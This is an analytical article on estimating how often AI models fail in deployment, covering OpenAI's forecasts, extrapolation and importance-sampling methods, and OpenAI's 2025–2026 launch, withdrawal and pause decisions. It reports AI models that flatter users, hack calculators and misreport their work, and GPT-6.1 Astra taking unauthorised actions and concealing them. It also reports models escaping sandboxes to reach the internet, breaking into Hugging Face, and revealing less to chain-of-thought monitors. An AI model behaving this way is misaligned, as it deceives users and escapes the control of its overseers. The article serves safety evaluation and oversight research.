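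*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, reports a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat forecasts and real rates. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was less than a factor of about 11. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 also produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations predate the problem by more than a year. An outside tester could therefore have found this failure using public data, without help from OpenAI.

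Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to work with tools as for the others. These six include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains few conversations in which a model works with tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

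Outsiders also lack the model's full chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for dishonesty. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, the average error factor in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 without it, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because it is hard to tell from a confident answer alone whether the model had doubts. Outsiders have more trouble checking a forecast after the release, because OpenAI holds the records of what its models told real users.

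### From a failure rate to a calibrated probability

OpenAI forecast a single number for each failure rate. It predicted 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, for example, but did not say how likely it thought a rate of 63.4 was, so nobody can check whether its confidence was justified. To allow this check, OpenAI would also have to state ranges, such as one that should contain the observed rate 95% of the time.

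Ranges that allowed only for sampling error would have been far too narrow. If OpenAI simulated about 200,000 replies and graded about 700,000 real ones, 95% ranges of this kind would have contained the observed rate in about 11 of the 20 categories, compared with about 19 if they were well calibrated. The rest of the error comes from the simulation and the traffic.

OpenAI could instead base its ranges on the size of its past errors. Across the three releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the logarithms of the errors followed a normal distribution, 95% of forecasts would be within a factor of about 3.2. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would occur less than once in a million forecasts, but it occurred once in 60. Large errors are evidently much more common than this distribution predicts, so a firm that relied on it would be badly overconfident about the failures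 that surprise it.

A range from each forecast divided by 3.6 to each forecast multiplied by 3.6 would have contained 19 of GPT-5.4's 20 rates. For harassment, the range would have been roughly 10 to 131 cases per 100,000 replies. But the factor of 3.6 comes from these same 20 results, so OpenAI would have to set it in advance and test it on later releases. The 20 results are also not independent, because one fault in the simulation can affect several categories.

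The study shows that a firm can register forecasts of failure rates in advance and score them against real use, and that doing so reveals errors the firm would otherwise have missed. It doesn't establish that OpenAI knows how far to trust its own forecasts.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that graders would flag 0.056% of the model's replies for harassment, or 56 per 100,000. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. It also expected lower rates in actual use, because the forecast excluded ChatGPT's other safeguards. That makes the forecast harder to check, since a lower observed rate could mean the safeguards worked or the forecast was wrong.

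In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast only 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three new models. Most of the 85% drop from the earlier figure probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment, because when it simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same method, it found no significant difference between them in this category.

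OpenAI acknowledged in the same card that it had changed the simulation too much to check its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, and said it would make such checks a priority. The changes left it without a second set of results to compare with GPT-5.4's. A firm can avoid this problem by running the old version of its method alongside the new one for one more release.

The GPT-5.6 card includes a useful check of the simulation. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with real use. The median error factor was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. The company also listed the changes it expected, including a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It counted a change as significant if noise had less than a 10% chance of producing a difference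 that large, and did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, that could produce up to two false alarms on average.

The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, this is weak evidence that the failure is gone. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had reported the number of simulated replies and shown that its simulation of GPT-5.5 reproduced that model's real rate of calculator hacking.

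For coding work inside OpenAI, the simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that users had not wanted, such as deleting data without permission. The company saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. This is evidence that the method can compare two models, although OpenAI did not state in its text a forecast rate that outsiders could score.

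OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra was also less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which the company's monitors read. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be because Astra's reasoning revealed less, and the number of flags alone can't show how much.

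## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI's simulations cannot measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, but a failure just below that rate would still happen about five times a day in a service that answers a million messages daily. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rare failures without testing millions of requests. Some measure how close a model comes to failing and extrapolate. Others deliberately make failures more common, then correct for the increase. Both methods can estimate probabilities that an ordinary test would record as zero, but their estimates can be badly wrong when users send a kind of request that the test left out.

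### Measuring near misses

If a test records only whether each reply was harmful, two queries can look equally safe even though the model would answer one of them harmfully once in 50 tries and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the share of replies that would show the unwanted behaviour if the model answered the same query many times.

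Suppose a firm measures this for 1,000 queries. The tenth highest value is roughly the level that one query in 100 reaches, and the highest is roughly the level that one in 1,000 reaches. If the values keep growing in the same way for rarer queries, the firm can forecast the level that one query in 100,000 will reach.

To make the growth follow a straight line, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

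ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The inner logarithm spreads out very small probabilities. With the outer one, the score can take any value from minus to plus infinity as p goes from 0 to 1, so a forecast can never give a probability above 1. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten highest scores gives a and b, and the other scores play no part. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n will exceed:

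Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))). (The published formula has a minus sign before b, apparently a misprint.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. One type, the Gumbel, has a tail that is straight on this scale, so Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. They expect this type rather than the other two because of an informal analogy with the way language models improve during training, so whether the line is straight needs to be tested for a given model and failure.

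### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

Suppose that among 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. For simplicity, this example uses a line through these two points instead of a fit to the ten highest. The line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and gives the following forecasts.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
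|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.22% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |

In powers of ten, the measured probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of queries rose tenfold. If it shrank by a third with each of two more tenfold increases, the probability would be 10^−1.78, or 1.7%.

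Queries other than the worst one can also fail. If the same line describes all the queries, their average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million. The recurrence probability is then about 12% for 100,000 new queries with one reply each, and about 74% for a million. An ordinary test with one reply to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures, and the rule of three would then have given an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, more than 2,000 times the extrapolated average. If the line is right, the extrapolation is far more informative than that test.

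### How accurate the forecasts were

For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues used requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast each model's behavior on sets of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

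The team compared their method with a log-normal one, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses it to estimate the extremes. Ordinary queries therefore largely determine the log-normal forecast for the most dangerous ones. The team measured average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table shows them converted to factors.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
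| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one failure, one reply per query | 19 times | 330 times |

The Gumbel-tail method was clearly better, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 47, partly because a minority of its forecasts were very bad. It came within a factor of ten of the worst query's true value 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. More data helped, and when the method used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten.

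Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, because the team usually measured the chance that the model would write one exact sentence. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. But 500 replies are too few to measure an elicitation probability much below 0.2%, so this accuracy applies to risks that were not especially rare.

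Another experiment tested whether a model would misbehave without a hostile user. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts for the worst system prompt missed the true probability by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The errors were 14 and 18 points when no system prompt in the test had made the model more than 50% likely to misbehave, which is when a firm would most need a forecast.

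For the worst query in the chemical and biological tests, the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal method. Overestimating the risk is the better error when a firm is deciding on a relaunch. However, each forecast was a single number with no range, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. With their 72% figure, a firm could give a rough range (a factor of ten either way) and say how often it should hold, but only for similar queries and models.

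### Estimating the risk of one query

Extrapolation needs accurate scores to start from. Calculating the chance of one exact sentence from the model's token probabilities takes little compute, but the chance of any harmful reply is much harder to measure. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a batch of 500 replies has a 95% chance of containing none.

Angell and colleagues reduce the work with importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They take replies from a second, less safe model and give each one a weight that corrects for the change of model. If q(x) is the probability that the unsafe model writes reply x, p(x) is the probability that the original model writes it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate from k replies is

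(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose half of the unsafe model's replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. About 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe model contribute to this estimate, whereas 500 replies from the original model would usually include no harmful ones.

The unsafe model has to stay close to the original, or a few replies with huge weights will dominate the result. The researchers create the unsafe model by activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs. They compare those numbers for harmful and harmless requests, identify a direction associated with refusing, and partly remove it. They can also mix the two models' token probabilities, or let the unsafe model begin a reply and the original finish it. They use 10% of the queries to search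 for the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

On the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling tests, estimates from 1,000 weighted replies per query generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across the experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and the reduction was largest where bad replies were rarest. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, although the team tested each with only 20 leading questions and two models.

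Even 10,000 ordinary replies are a weak check on the smallest estimates. If ten are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out queries for which ordinary sampling found no harmful replies. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply at 5 in a trillion. At that rate, a tester would need about 200 billion ordinary replies to expect one failure, so nobody has confirmed the figure.

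Such estimates can be much too low without any sign of a problem. Suppose the original model fails in a particular way once in 10,000 replies, and steering doesn't make that failure more common. A batch of 500 weighted replies will miss it 95% of the time. In the other batches, the estimate will usually be about 20 times too high. Importance sampling is unbiased because these errors average out, but a firm that runs it once will probably get an estimate that is too low.

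The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers have for their own models but outside testers usually lack for commercial ones. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from fairly small models that do not reason in writing first.

### Rewording and the test on 7,725 queries

An accurate estimate for one query is little help in predicting the risk from another. Angell and colleagues told another model, Grok-3, to paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each and not to look for attacks. The worst rewording of one request about spreading prejudice raised the chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1.3 in 10 million to 28%, a factor of about two million. Large changes were common. In a subset of 100 requests, 11% of the originals produced at least one harmful reply in 100 attempts, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings.

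To judge a patch, a firm therefore needs a distribution of risks across many queries. The 309 requests and 25 rewordings gave the team 7,725 queries, which they split at random. They used 30% of them to predict the risk on the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if one query in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new queries will include at least one such query. The predictions closely matched the results for the other 70% at different risk levels.

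This is a much easier test than forecasting what new users will ask. The team split the rewordings rather than the original requests, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The chance that all 25 versions of a given request landed in the larger group is about one in 7,500. Keeping whole requests out of the first group would have better tested how well the method handles new subjects.

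The prediction also didn't extrapolate. The researchers took F directly from the measured risks, so the formula gives a probability of zero for any level above the highest one measured. It can estimate how often known levels of risk will turn up, but not how much worse an unseen query could be. Angell and colleagues suggest supplying their estimates to the Gumbel-tail method, which would address this but would again rely on the straight line.

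### Estimating a failure without finding one

Both teams built on an earlier, narrower version of the problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a model would produce one particular token next, given inputs generated in a specified way. The models they studied always choose the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the input.

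The researchers used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of artificial input, such as strings of random English words. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model. They then chose tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model, so few that ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

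Two of the methods used importance sampling: they chose inputs that made the target token more likely, then reweighted the results. One treated each input position separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time and accounted for interactions between tokens, which helped on the larger models.

Importance sampling doesn't work if the search never finds an input that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but estimating how often the code appears is easy, because a good hash behaves like a random number. A hidden trigger phrase could pose the same difficulty for someone testing a chatbot.

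Activation extrapolation avoids the search by recording the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs and estimating how often they would reach values that produce the target token. The better of Wu and Hilton's two versions splits each set of activations into two parts, one of which lies in a direction that favours the token. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,000 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the token. This works only if the two parts vary independently, but the procedure guarantees only the weaker condition that they are uncorrelated.

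Importance sampling scored best in these experiments, followed by activation extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) showed that this ranking depended partly on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton's rule penalises an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high, and gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite scores, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A firm can't do this with a real failure because it doesn't know the true probability.

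Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu proposed a scoring rule that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages, just as a one-in-a-million chance can be the product of six one-in-ten chances. The new method was usually more accurate when the rule penalized both kinds of error equally, but activation extrapolation scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

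For a dangerous failure, a firm might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate the probability. It should then present the result as a cautious figure, because such a method can't give calibrated probabilities without a correction.

None of these results shows that the methods work on a commercial chatbot. The models had at most four layers, the inputs were random tokens, and the failure being estimated was a single word or part of one. A firm could block a single word, as Wu and Hilton point out. Parulekar and Liu write that the new method may find activations that no real text would produce, and call its estimates diagnostic evidence, not guarantees.

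### How a small change in slope alters the forecast

Jones and colleagues extended the idea from single tokens to dangerous answers and large commercial models, but this meant relying on a line through ten points. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, chance gives the best possible estimate of its slope from ten scores a standard error of about a third of the slope. The table shows how this error changes the earlier example if the line still passes through the highest measured score. A steeper line means that risky queries become rare more quickly.

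| Slope | Worst of 100,000 queries | At least one failure in 100,000 replies | Queries that fail more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third shallower | 6.5% | 32% | 1 in 18 million |
| 10% shallower | 2.4% | 16% | 1 in 550 million |
| As measured | 1.7% | 12% | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| 10% steeper | 1.2% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| A third steeper | 0.7% | 8% | 1 in 320 billion |

The recurrence probability over 100,000 replies is fairly stable because it depends largely on queries not far beyond the measured ones. The last column varies by a factor of about 18,000. If the line is straight, a firm could defend a forecast of "between 8% and 32%" for a small relaunch. Any single figure for how many users will find a prompt that produces the failure more often than not would be hard to defend.

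A firm can narrow these ranges by scoring more queries and using more than ten of the highest scores. If the tail curves, though, using more scores may make the forecast worse, because the added scores lie further from the extreme end of the tail.

### A test in which every forecast was too low

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites seven papers from 2026 alone that adapt rare-event estimation to language models. The closest thing to a replication of the Gumbel-tail method is Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They took real WildChat prompts that had been marked as toxic and scored each one by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

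In one example, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, a set only about eight times as large. The forecast was about 60 times too low. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but 8 of the 40 sets they examined for this model had worse underestimates. Jones and colleagues' errors were mostly overestimates, on queries that one model wrote from one set of instructions. Those queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

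Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three parts. The first comes from chance in which queries reach the test, and it tends to make forecasts too high when ranks are assigned to the scores in the usual way. The second comes from fitting a straight line to a curved trend, which can push the forecast either way. The third makes forecasts too low, and it occurs when a risky kind of query is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release. Fitting a better line can't correct this third error, because there may be no information about the missing kind in the measured scores.

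Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that forecasts from a small set of inputs match the risks on a large one, while discouraging changes that would make the model riskier. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so a typical error became about eight times smaller. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3.

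Training a model to make its failures more predictable could be useful after a patch. Safety training that lowers every score by the same factor leaves the shape of the score distribution's tail unchanged, so a model can become safer while forecasts of its failures remain just as wrong. But a firm can train for predictability only on the kinds of request it has thought to include.

### New tools, new users and attackers

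A new tool can add the kind of query that the test lacks. Suppose that after the relaunch in the earlier example, one query in 50,000 uses a new connection to other software, and the model fails on half of these. A test of 1,000 queries, even one drawn from the new traffic, would have a 98% chance of including none of them. The forecast for 100,000 replies would still be 12%, but the true recurrence probability would be 68%. Williams and colleagues suggest making rare failures easier to measure by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. They acknowledge that this would not be enough if a new model's abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out.

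New users can change the probability that a failure returns, even if they send only the kinds of queries the firm has already seen. If the riskiest 1% of queries became 10% of traffic, perhaps because the model reached a group with different interests, the recurrence probability would rise from 12% to about 73%. The straight line could still describe each group correctly, but the firm would be applying it to the wrong mix of queries.

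An attacker makes the forecast more unreliable because he doesn't choose queries at random. In the example, the worst of 100,000 queries gets a harmful reply only 1.7% of the time, but someone who finds it and sends it 100 times has an 81% chance of getting at least one. He can also reword it, and Angell and colleagues' results show how much rewording may help even without a deliberate search for an attack. Jones and colleagues simulated people trying to misuse the model, but the simulated attackers never adjusted their queries to its answers. The study also left out any change in the kinds of query between the test and deployment.

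Jones and colleagues propose forecasting after release too, using the queries that actually arrive, which would catch some of these changes. If the firm in the example scored 200,000 real queries soon after adding the tool, it would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one that used the tool, and would probably see about four. It could then correct the forecast or switch the tool off, but about two of those users would already have received a harmful reply.

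## OpenAI's launch decisions in 2025 and 2026

A firm has to decide whether to release a model, withdraw it or keep training it even when it can't estimate the rarest failures. OpenAI has publicly explained several such decisions. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. In September 2026 it withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and separately stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI didn't publish what failure rate would have changed any of these decisions.

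### Why OpenAI released a model that flattered users

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

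Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that work part of its launch checks. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

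OpenAI sided with the users who had tried the model, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". A larger trial would not have helped, because the A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and people often like being flattered. Suppose that 52% of users prefer the new version. With 1,000 users, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55%, so the firm might hesitate. With a million, it runs from 51.9% to 52.1%, and the firm would be almost certain that users prefer the new version, but would know no more about whether it is good for them.

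The ratings OpenAI used to decide whether the update was fit for release were similar to ones that had probably helped to cause the fault. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that reward signals rate highly more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

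Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, which include a whole section against sycophancy. Outsiders could therefore see that the model broke a published rule, but OpenAI had not turned that rule into a launch test.

OpenAI concluded after two days of monitoring that the model was misbehaving. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

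OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It added tests for sycophancy and said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release. It also committed to using testers' judgement or indirect measurements as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would offer some updates to volunteers first and list known limitations when it announced changes, even small ones.

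These rules would probably have stopped the April update if OpenAI had followed them. But they don't specify how many testers have to object, or how sycophantic a model has to be before OpenAI holds it back, so outsiders can't tell whether a later launch complied.

### What the GPT-5 system card reported

Three months later, OpenAI published measurements of sycophancy in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In an offline test where lower is better, the most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before replying scored 0.040. OpenAI also gave the faster model to some users and checked a random sample of replies. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

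The offline score is hard to interpret. It reflects the level of sycophancy, so 0.052 does not necessarily mean that 5.2% of replies were sycophantic. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced the training signal and the published result, the model may have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that the grader detects, for example by dropping obvious praise while still agreeing with whatever the user believes. The measurement on real traffic reduces this concern somewhat, since it found a similar improvement on ordinary requests, but a grader that fails to detect the same kinds of sycophancy would have missed them there too.

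A reader also cannot calculate a recurrence probability from a 69% fall without knowing the rate it fell from. If 1% of GPT-4o's replies to free users had been sycophantic, the new rate would be 0.31%, and someone who received 100 replies would have a 27% chance of seeing at least one sycophantic one. If the old rate had been 10%, the new rate would be 3.1% and the chance would be 96%. OpenAI published neither rate, although it must have estimated both to calculate the fall.

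The comparison also leaves out the version of GPT-4o that caused the trouble, which OpenAI had withdrawn in April. The baseline for GPT-5 was the version in use shortly before August. The card shows that OpenAI could measure this failure in real use three months after admitting it had no launch test for it. But the card includes no maximum rate that GPT-5 had to meet, and only OpenAI could repeat the measurement on its users' conversations.

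### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it told users about the work it had done.

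Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in both areas, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model would go ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about which actions it had taken.

OpenAI's evidence was therefore a comparison with the previous model. If a new model fails the same tests more often than the last one, it has probably got worse, even if the firm doesn't know how often either would fail with real users. But doubling a failure rate of one in 10 million has very different consequences from doubling a rate of one in 100. OpenAI published neither model's rate, and it did not say whether "the bar" was a fixed maximum or a rule that a new model must be no worse than the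 last.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose, for example, that a model meets an obstacle in each of 1,000 tasks. It could get past 900 of them by permitted means, but the other 100 only by doing something the user has not allowed.

| Behaviour at an obstacle | Tasks abandoned needlessly | Unauthorised actions |
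|---|---|---|
| Always persists | 0 | 100 |
| Persists half the time, at random | 450 | 50 |
| Always gives up | 900 | 0 |
| Recognises the right choice 90% of the time | 90 | 10 |

Training that only makes a model more or less persistent moves it among the first three rows. A model can improve on both counts only by getting better at recognising when it lacks permission, as in the last row. GPT-6.1 Astra's results would fit a model that had mainly become more persistent, although OpenAI has not given this explanation.

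A limit on unauthorised actions alone would favour the model that does the least work. To know whether a successor had improved, outsiders would need the rates of both unauthorised actions and unfinished tasks, just as they would need Gemini's rates of both errors and refusals.

The dishonest reports make the unauthorised actions harder to count. If a model takes 40 unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks and its summaries leave out three quarters of them, anyone relying on the summaries will find only 10. Graders can avoid this by checking the record of the model's tool use. Most users will not have time to do this, so they are more exposed to this failure than OpenAI's testers.

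### Reactions and what happened to the model afterwards

The academics quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* generally welcomed the decision but wanted someone other than OpenAI to have a say. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for government-led regulation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was plainly right, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he pointed out that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He also warned that testing one agent may not predict how a group of agents will behave.

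Barez said that a firm can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem without removing the cause, so it needs evidence that the improvement extends beyond those tests. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it hoped to train future models from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. If the base model contributed to the problem, a successor could have the same problem and still pass the tests that OpenAI had used in training.

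Tests built from past failures can also miss new ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests based on those failures, improved its monitoring and restored limited access. Passing the new tests is good evidence that a model won't repeat those failures, but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen.

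As of 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still used GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. While the model stays unreleased, nobody can learn how often it would fail with users. Real use can show that OpenAI was wrong to release a model, as it did with GPT-4o, but not that it was wrong to withhold one. A record based only on released models will therefore provide little evidence of whether the company's standards are too strict.

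### The training pause of September 2026

In September, OpenAI paused the training of models still in development. The pause did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, which was a separate case.

OpenAI had already slowed its training that summer. In July, models it was testing had left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release and described stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet. In September, a research model nevertheless used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*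 (2026).

Reports disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts it on 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's date would mean that OpenAI waited 18 days before pausing, so it is probably a misprint for 20 September.

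Whether the September incident was a recurrence depends on how the failure class is defined. If the class is "a model in training or testing reaches the internet without permission", the failure returned 33 days after OpenAI announced measures against it. If the class is defined by cause, a configuration error may well count as a new failure. OpenAI had also warned in August that it had not finished moving its research to the more secure systems. It had not stated a probability that a model would get out again, so there was no forecast to check against the incident.

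The August post did include some numerical limits. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Outsiders with access to OpenAI's logs could in principle hold it to these time limits, but they limit only how long an incident lasts once the system detects it, not how often incidents happen.

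### What OpenAI tested before it resumed

During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. It also barred live internet access while training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October but did not explain the decision publicly until 23 October, so outsiders could not examine the evidence beforehand.

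OpenAI summed up the results by saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that take more effort, or that the monitors would notice, could still exist. It is unclear from press reports of the statement whether the agents repeated the whole exercise after the repairs, or how many attempts there were. Without the number of attempts, readers cannot put an upper limit on the chance of escape.

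Finding and repairing weaknesses makes a system safer, but a long list of repairs could also mean that many more remain. A firm can estimate how many by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 10 weaknesses and the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second team has found 40% of the weaknesses that the first team found. If it also found 40% of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so they have missed about 6. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low when some weaknesses are much harder to find than others, or when both teams search in the same way, as two teams of agents running on the same model probably would.

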